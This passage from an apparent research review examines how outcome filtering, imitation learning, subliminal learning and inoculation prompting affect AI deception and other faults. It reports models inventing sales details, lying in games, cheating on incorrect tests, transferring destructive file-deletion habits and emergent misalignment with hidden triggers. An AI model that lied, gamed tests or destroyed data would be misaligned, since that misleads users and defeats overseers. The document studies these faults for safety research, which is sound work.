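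GPT-4o, using web search, rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims above 50 as accurate. These ratings do not measure honesty, because a model can repeat a mistake it learned from a website without contradicting any information it has. He and colleagues could identify known falsehoods because the game software recorded what each player knew.

### Whether deception paid

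The studies should agree with the odds formula if deception helped the message writers win and outright lying did not help the game players. El and Zou do not report how often misleading messages beat honest ones, but we can work out how often they would have had to. Let q be the share of messages that are misleading, and w the chance that a misleading message beats an honest one on the same subject. A kept message is misleading either when both versions are, or when only one is and it wins. The share among kept messages is therefore

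> q′ = q² + 2q(1 − q)w

If w is one half, the share stays at q. If misleading messages always win, a rare fault can at most about double.

Qwen's rise in misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43% would require misleading pitches to beat honest ones about 79% of the time. Llama's much smaller rise would require them to win 53% of the time. The fall in disinformation in Llama's posts would require posts with invented figures to win 42% of the time. These estimates assume that the model reproduces the kept messages exactly, and they are rough because the counts are small.

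The formula doesn't fully account for the largest increase. Even if posts with invented figures had won every time, filtering would have raised Qwen's rate from 1.66% to only 3.29%, but El and Zou measured 3.97%. The true starting rate may have been higher than 1.66%, or fine-tuning may have encouraged invention in some way other than selection. Checking which posts won during training would help settle this.

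The simulated audience saw the two messages but not the product description, biography or article, so it could not tell which details the model had made up, and misleading it carried little risk. After text feedback, one model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the description did not mention the material. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know more and may penalise made-up details. In their survey, people preferred Llama's pitches after text feedback to its earlier ones in 56% of choices, but the survey measured which pitch made people more likely to buy, not whether they could spot false claims.

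In the games, other players can check many claims, and lying can expose the liar. Reinforcement learning moves a model towards behaviour that wins, so its effects give some indication of which kinds of deception helped. During this training, known falsehoods declined and framing almost doubled. Imitating winners had already reduced known falsehoods and increased framing, and selection by outcome may have contributed to that earlier change. But the demonstrators may also have lied less and framed more in all their games, including those they lost.

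The original *AI-LieDar* results show how hard it is to tell whether honesty makes an agent less successful. Su and colleagues tested six models, all now old, and had a judge score how well each achieved its goal.

| Model | Truthful | Partial lie | Falsification | Goal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 53% | 6% | 75% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 40% | 50% | 9% | 73% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 35% | 44% | 21% | 75% |
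| GPT-3.5 | 31% | 39% | 30% | 74% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10% | 75% | 15% | 61% |
| Llama-3-70B | 7% | 63% | 30% | 71% |

The more truthful models were at least as successful as the others. But when Su and colleagues instructed a single model, GPT-4o, to be truthful or to lie, its goal scores changed by as much as 15% in scenarios with something to gain, such as a sale, and were lower when it was told to be truthful. The effect was much smaller when the agent was protecting a reputation or someone's feelings. A researcher who pooled all six models' conversations and kept the successes would keep a slightly larger share of GPT-4o's conversations than of Llama's, and GPT-4o was the more honest of the two. If the researcher filtered only GPT-4o's conversations, the ones in which it lied could be more likely to be kept.

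An agent can also succeed honestly. In one scenario, GPT-4o had to persuade tenants of an apartment complex to renew their leases, although it knew that noisy renovations were coming. It told a noise-sensitive tenant about the work, offered a discount and flexible terms, and got the renewal.

Hackenburg and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether false claims persuade people. They told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information in some conversations and to use facts and evidence in others. When the model was told to fabricate, the share of accurate claims was 2.5 percentage points lower. Persuasion was 0.7 points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant. The test was weak because the instruction changed accuracy so little.

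They also compared all the combinations of model, instructions and training in their studies. Versions that made more claims were more persuasive. But among versions that made the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive, and in two of four sets of conversations they were less so. The amount of information seems to be what persuaded people.

Giving more information can still lower accuracy. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, it made about 28 claims per conversation instead of 9, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Reply selection also led the Llama models to make about 1.15 more claims per conversation. Selecting for persuasion can therefore make false claims more common even when they persuade no one, because they come along with something that does.

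### Whether the demonstrators were more honest

A clone can also become more honest by imitating demonstrators who were more honest than it was. This effect can't explain El and Zou's results, because their models learned from their own messages. In the other studies, the clones learned mostly from stronger models.

He and colleagues did not measure their demonstrators' honesty. But one of the three, GPT-4o, had the lowest falsification rate in the original *AI-LieDar* test, at 6%. We can't compare this directly with the untrained Qwen3-4B's 62%, because different models played the other party and judged the answers. Still, GPT-4o told many partial lies and few outright ones. A model that picked up GPT-4o's habits would falsify less and give more truthful answers and more partial lies, as the clone did. It would have had to learn those habits from party games, the only training data.

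Hackenburg and colleagues measured how accurate the demonstrators were in political persuasion. In the study that supplied the training conversations, 85% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 74% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model and 69% for a Llama model with 8 billion. About three quarters of the conversations eligible for selection came from GPT-4o. Imitating the eligible conversations should make the Llama models more accurate, whether or not the researchers select the most persuasive ones.

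Part of this gain could reflect the judge's preferences, because the fact-checker was also a version of GPT-4o. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers. But the professionals checked only messages written by GPT-4o, so their agreement does not show that it judged Llama's claims equally well.

Demonstrators who are more honest than the untrained model can hide the harm that filtering does. Suppose the untrained model lies in 20% of conversations, and the demonstrators lie in 100 of their 1,000. Lying helps, so 60 of those 100 conversations succeed, compared with 360 of the other 900.

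| Training data | Share of the clone's conversations with a lie |
|---|---|
| No imitation | 20% |
| All the demonstrators' conversations | 10% |
| Only the successful ones | 14.3% |
| Only the failed ones | 6.9% |

A researcher who compares the untrained model with the clone of the winners sees lying fall from 20% to 14.3%, but without the filter it would have fallen to 10%. The comparison can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the untrained model lied in only 2% of conversations and lying halved the demonstrators' chance of success, filtering would reduce the share of conversations with lies from 10% to 5.3%. Lying would still rise from 2% to 5.3% after training, and the researcher might blame the filter.

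### The missing control

None of the three studies trained a model on unselected or losing transcripts. Each compares an untrained model with one that underwent both fine-tuning and selection, so it cannot separate their effects. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether selecting winners to imitate increases or reduces deception.

El and Zou come closest, because a model that imitates all its own messages should in theory stay the same. In practice, fine-tuning can still change it. If the researcher generates the training messages at a low temperature, for example, the model's common habits become more common even without a filter. A control trained on a random choice between each pair of messages would show how much of the change in Qwen and Llama came from the audience's preferences.

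The experiment on political conversations separates the effect of selecting replies from the effect of imitating them. The same Llama model writes the replies with and without selection, so accuracy falls by 2.2 percentage points because persuasive replies are chosen. A model trained to imitate the chosen replies would probably become less accurate too, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not train one.

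He and colleagues' games would allow a full comparison, since the demonstrators lost 194 of them. One could train one clone on the 194 lost games, another on 194 won games and a third on 194 games drawn at random from all 486, with the same settings. Comparing the won-game clone with the random-game clone would show the effect of selecting winners, and comparing the random-game clone with the untrained model would show the effect of imitation.

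Each set should contain the same mix of demonstrators and roles, because some roles require more deception than others. Several training runs on each set would also help, because results vary from run to run. When He and colleagues repeated a lighter version of their reinforcement learning ten times, win rates on the unfamiliar games ranged from 40.6% to 50.8%.

The tests would also have to be larger than most described here. With the usual statistical threshold, a researcher would need about 900 conversations from each clone for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 14.3% in the example above. He et al. used 290 *AI-LieDar* dialogues. To detect a change as small as Qwen's in sales pitches, from 0.91% to 1.43%, El and Zou would have needed about 6,700 pitches from each version of the model instead of 1,024.

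## Traits that remain after the bad transcripts are removed

Suppose the researcher reads all 1,000 buyers' conversations and deletes every one that contains an invented price. In the ideal calculation, the clone then never invents a price, because it assigns zero probability to any turn that doesn't occur in its training data. If the check catches only 90% of the 200 conversations with an invented price, 20 of the remaining 820 still contain one, which reduces the share from 20% to 2.4%.

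But the calculation only covers histories like those in the recordings. On other histories, the clone's behaviour depends on how it generalises, and several experiments since 2025 have produced clones with a fault that none of their training examples showed. Most of these experiments used number sequences, computer code or file management instead of social dialogue. They are good evidence that a trait can survive the deletion of every visible example, but we can't infer from them how often this would happen in a bargaining agent.

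### A preference learned from lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up another model's preferences, and even its harmful tendencies, from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. They called this **subliminal learning**. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the experiment in four steps:

1. They instructed a demonstrator, Qwen2.5-7B, to love a particular animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
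2. They deleted every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They put 50 questions to the clone, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each, and counted the answers that named the animal.

Before training, the model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving demonstrator, it did so in up to 50.4% with its default instructions. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) finds such transfer in all eight new training tasks it tries.

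The effect mostly requires the demonstrator and the clone to start as the same model. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues explains why, and a simplified version of the argument is short. Let δ be the small change that gave the demonstrator its trait. For a given input, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the model's adjustable numbers into a change in its output. The demonstrator's output then differs from the untrained copy's by about Jδ. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the copy by

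> Δ = η JᵀJδ

where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the demonstrator's is

> δ · Δ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The first step therefore never moves the copy away from the demonstrator, and it moves the copy closer whenever their outputs differ. This holds whether the input is about wolves or numbers. If the two models start from different parameters, they have different J matrices and the argument no longer works.

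The theorem's guarantee covers only that first step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that later steps start from different parameters, where training on the same data may no longer push towards the trait. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a demonstrator that has moved further from the shared starting point gives a clearer signal at first, but the clone may recover a smaller fraction of the demonstrator's change.

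Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that an instruction to love cats shifts a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, in a fairly constant direction. Training on the demonstrator's number lists shifted the clone's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers undid this shift in the clone, more than half of the trait-related behaviour disappeared. They could also predict which of 16 animal preferences would transfer. If adding an animal's direction to the untrained model didn't change its answers, the clone didn't learn to prefer that animal.

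### How fragile the effect is

Two groups found that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each matrix. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, an addition of rank 8 has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Blank and colleagues also found no effect from full fine-tuning in three models. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results with OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

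The clone's system prompt, the standing instruction it receives before a conversation, also affects how often it names wolves. The table shows this rate for clones trained at rank 8. Each prompt introduced the model as Qwen, introduced it as ChatGPT, or was empty, with no other differences.

| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
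| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

In each column, the clone that named wolves most often was the one tested with its training prompt. A test with a different prompt could miss the preference almost entirely.

Small edits to the data, such as shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text, can also destroy the signal, according to experiments cited in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). But the paraphrasing model must not have the trait itself, because Blank and colleagues found the same kind of transfer in data paraphrased by a model with the trait.

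For social agents, the risk should be greatest when a model learns from its own conversations, because the model that produced the conversations and the model trained on them are then versions of the same model. This happens in the self-training rounds in SOTOPIA-π and in Liao and colleagues' version of Deal or No Deal. When Mistral-7B is trained to imitate GPT-4, the two models do not share a starting point.

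### A habit of deleting things

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a way of acting can also remain after filtering. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete a file, close an account or do something similarly destructive. The trained model then wrote plans for safe tasks, such as producing a report. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "wipe" or "clean", and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the rest.

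They tested the clone on ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete something or take a reversible action. They also trained two control clones. One learned from a demonstrator trained on random harmless tasks, and the other from a demonstrator trained on the original 150 tasks with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one.

| Model | Destructive action first, single plan | Destructive action first, several turns | Multi-turn episodes that destroyed something |
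|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Clone, random tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Clone, reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Clone, destructive actions | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls matter because even the clone of the harmless demonstrator chose more destructive actions when it had to write a single plan. The demonstrators wrote short plans that went straight to one action, and the clones copied this. In the multi-turn test, where a clone could look things up before acting, both controls behaved much like the untrained model, but the clone of the destructive demonstrator did not. Explicit prohibitions still nearly always worked.

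The size of the effect is very uncertain. In three training runs, the clone chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the single-plan tests. Dang and colleagues also had a language model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. It removed one of 1,200 plans, and the average rate afterwards was 41.8%, no lower than before.

The experiments didn't identify what transmitted the habit. The surviving plans contained milder actions than the reversible demonstrator's plans for the same tasks, so copying the visible choices should have made the clone more cautious. One possible cause is the filter itself. It deleted 84%, 39% and 68% of the destructive demonstrator's plans in the three runs, but almost none of the controls' plans. In the first run, the surviving plans covered only 22 of the 60 tasks. The selection of remaining tasks could influence the clone even if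 every remaining plan is harmless. But larger models also picked up the habit when the filter had kept most of their data, so heavy deletion isn't necessary for the effect.

Deleting conversations with invented prices could skew a bargaining dataset in a similar way. If buyers mostly invent prices when a seller is stubborn, the remaining conversations contain few stubborn sellers. The clone then has few examples of how to deal with one honestly.

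### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found a way for a fault to survive that is easier to understand. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test. The model could pass all the tests only by cheating, with code that recognised the incorrect test and returned the wrong answer it required. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and the model cheated in 28% of its answers.

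The researchers then generated ten answers per problem and kept only honest ones. An LLM judge did most of the checking, and the researchers read through the answers and removed two or three cheats it had missed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the final 146 examples, both with and without the prompt that encouraged cheating. The model cheated less after training with the prompt. After training without it, the model cheated significantly more than it had before, even though every training answer was honest.

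The training examples included the model's reasoning, which still showed the influence of the removed prompt. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered building in a workaround for the incorrect tests but decided to write the correct logic first. Azarbal and colleagues propose that a clone trained on such examples without the prompt learns to reason about cheating by default, which sometimes leads it to cheat.

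Azarbal and colleagues tested this explanation by training other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. When trained without the prompt, GPT-4o cheated more than it had before training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. But all of them cheated more than when they were trained with the prompt, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on a shared starting model. They didn't train a model on the code without the reasoning, which would show more directly how much the reasoning contributes. They tested only this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

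The same thing could happen with a sales agent. Suppose a developer tells the demonstrator to close the deal whatever it takes, deletes the conversations with lies, and trains the clone on the rest without that instruction. The remaining reasoning may still include thoughts about what the customer is unlikely to check. Developers have a good reason to keep the reasoning in the training data, because Hua and colleagues' clones bargained better with it.

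### How a narrow fault can spread

A check may also miss some faults, and training on them can affect more than the behaviour they demonstrate. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this **emergent misalignment**.

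The training examples don't need to look harmful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) got the same effect in *Inoculation Prompting* from answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. A filter for dishonest or dangerous content would miss those answers. Researchers at Anthropic later reported emergent misalignment in a model that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced part of that result at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

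Diluting the bad examples with good ones can hide the problem without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of their standard questions. When they also told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25.0%. With this instruction, the rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

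A smaller effect remained when a model trained on insecure code was then trained on 10,000 helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers in 0.41% of cases with the coding format, about ten times the rate without it.

The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. By analogy, a clone trained on a few overlooked lies about prices might pass a general honesty test and still lie when making a sale. A test of such a clone should therefore use conversations that closely resemble its training data.

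Deceptive training data doesn't always make a model worse elsewhere. The clone that He and colleagues trained on successful play in hidden-role games told fewer outright lies outside the games than it had before the training. One possible reason is that the games openly call for deception, so the clone could fit its training data without becoming more deceptive in general. Inoculation prompting, one of the proposed remedies, relies on the same idea.

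### Scoring examples by the model's activations

If a fault is hard to see in the text, a researcher can look for it in the model's activations. Chen and colleagues developed a tool for this in 2025, the **persona vector**. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an automatic procedure starts from a description of a trait, such as dishonesty, and collects the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

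> v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

To screen training data, the researcher runs the model on each recorded reply and scores the reply by how far the model's activations lie along the trait direction v. The researcher then subtracts the score of the model's own reply to the same history. The difference estimates how strongly the example would pull the model towards the trait, and the researcher can delete or inspect the examples where it is largest.

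This kind of screening needs access to the model's activations, which users of closed models usually don't have. The researcher also has to know which trait to look for. Averaging over a whole reply could miss a trait that shows in only a few words. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) scores examples in a related way, by how much more probable they are when the model is told to show the trait. Five tokens per example accounted for 67% of the total difference in data from an owl-loving model, and 71% in data from a model told to give malicious responses. In bargaining, a vector for dishonesty might also flag harmless bluffs such as "this is my final offer".

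Newer methods try to reduce some of these drawbacks. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* introduces STIFLE, which looks for hidden traits without a list of suspected ones, and reports that it prevents their transfer without harming performance on the task. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) changes the training procedure, not the data. Its models acquired less of the unwanted preference and improved at mathematics about as much as models given ordinary fine-tuning.

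### Naming the fault during training

**Inoculation prompting** keeps the bad examples but adds an instruction to commit the fault. A researcher could put "You make up prices of comparable items" at the start of the buyers' transcripts, train the clone on them, and leave the instruction out when the clone bargains with real sellers. Unlike outcome-conditioned training, this doesn't require a label for each conversation.

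This is probably because the instruction makes the fault less surprising. Suppose the model gives an invented price a probability of 0.05 after a refusal. When there are two options, a training step raises the model's preference for the recorded one in proportion to 1 minus that option's probability, which gives a factor of 0.95 here. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.80, the factor is only 0.20. Fitting the example then requires less change to the model's general behaviour.

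Tan and colleagues illustrate inoculation by training a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model learned to use capitals but almost never answered in Spanish without the instruction. It used capitals less often than it did after training without the instruction, so inoculation also weakened the habit they wanted to keep. Telling models during training that they were malicious and evil greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. They also found early signs that inoculation works against subliminal learning.

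Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) came closer to social dialogue in a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on 24,000 replies from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's views. They chose replies that were both persuasive and toxic, much as outcome filtering might select an abusive but effective argument. Four of the five training instructions they tried, such as one asking for a very mean and disrespectful response, made the model less abusive than adding a safety instruction only at test time. Its replies were also rated slightly more persuasive, though the LLM judge may simply have preferred politer ones.

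The method depends heavily on wording. When Wichers and colleagues tried to stop a model from learning to agree with users' mistakes in a mathematics task, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". They recommend choosing instructions that reliably produce the fault in the untrained model, so developers must know the fault beforehand. Early experiments suggested that longer training can weaken the protection. Two of the six models they tested also became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

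More seriously, tests in 2026 found that restoring the inoculation instruction can bring the bad behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on confident wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for obviously incorrect answers. When they restored the instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In another experiment, models learned to present themselves as Hitler under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the inoculated models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did when given the instruction again. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. An operator who tells an inoculated buyer never to make up prices might therefore cause it to make them up.

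Several variants try to limit such triggers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) inoculates more selectively. In all 36 of its comparisons with ordinary inoculation, the unwanted behaviour was less common under prompts that didn't ask for it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a separately trained addition to the model and reports fewer unexpected triggers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented word, but prompts containing that word still made misalignment more common, often even when the prompt negated the word.

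### Choosing a different demonstrator

Subliminal learning mostly depends on a shared starting model, so a developer can also use a different one for the clone. Blank and colleagues found that a trait's direction in one model was much less useful for predicting another model's text, which fits the weak transfer between models. But Azarbal and colleagues' experiment showed that a different starting model does not protect against suspicious reasoning that the clone can read.

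Dang and colleagues' results are hard to interpret when the demonstrator and the student are different models. When Qwen2.5-7B learned from the destructive Llama model's filtered plans, its rate of destructive first actions rose from 16.2% to an average of 25.5% across three runs, but in one run it fell to 3.6%. The average increase of 9.3 percentage points is smaller than the 15.2 points that a harmless demonstrator had caused in Llama, so the style of the plans could explain it.

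Switching demonstrators may also make inoculation less effective. In the trivia experiment, when the instruction was restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time if it had learned from its own wrong answers, but about 22% of the time if it had learned from Qwen3-32B's. A developer who chooses a different model to avoid subliminal learning may therefore leave a stronger trigger.

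Changing the demonstrator doesn't help if the trait comes from the judge. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning picked up a trait from an LLM judge's scores in 17 of 48 experimental designs, including some in which the models wrote only numbers. The transfer disappeared when the researchers removed the difference in reward between judges. Outcome filtering with an LLM judge also uses the judge's scores to select training data, but the experiment didn't test filtering.

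The simplest remedy is to choose a demonstrator that behaves better, if one with enough skill is available. Dang and colleagues cloned a demonstrator that preferred reversible actions, and the clone chose a reversible action in 82.7% of tasks that called for deletion, compared with 1.0% for the untrained model. Good habits can therefore transfer too, even to situations where they are unhelpful. This may be ordinary imitation, because the filter hadn't removed the reversible actions from the training data.

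This remedy also has some support from a study of multi-turn social agents. Hackenburg and colleagues' Llama models became more accurate after imitating mostly GPT-4o, though the study didn't compare demonstrators directly. The experiments on inoculation and trait directions described here did not use such agents. Wichers and colleagues' Reddit test came closest, but each reply was a single message, so the model never had to answer someone who questioned its claims.
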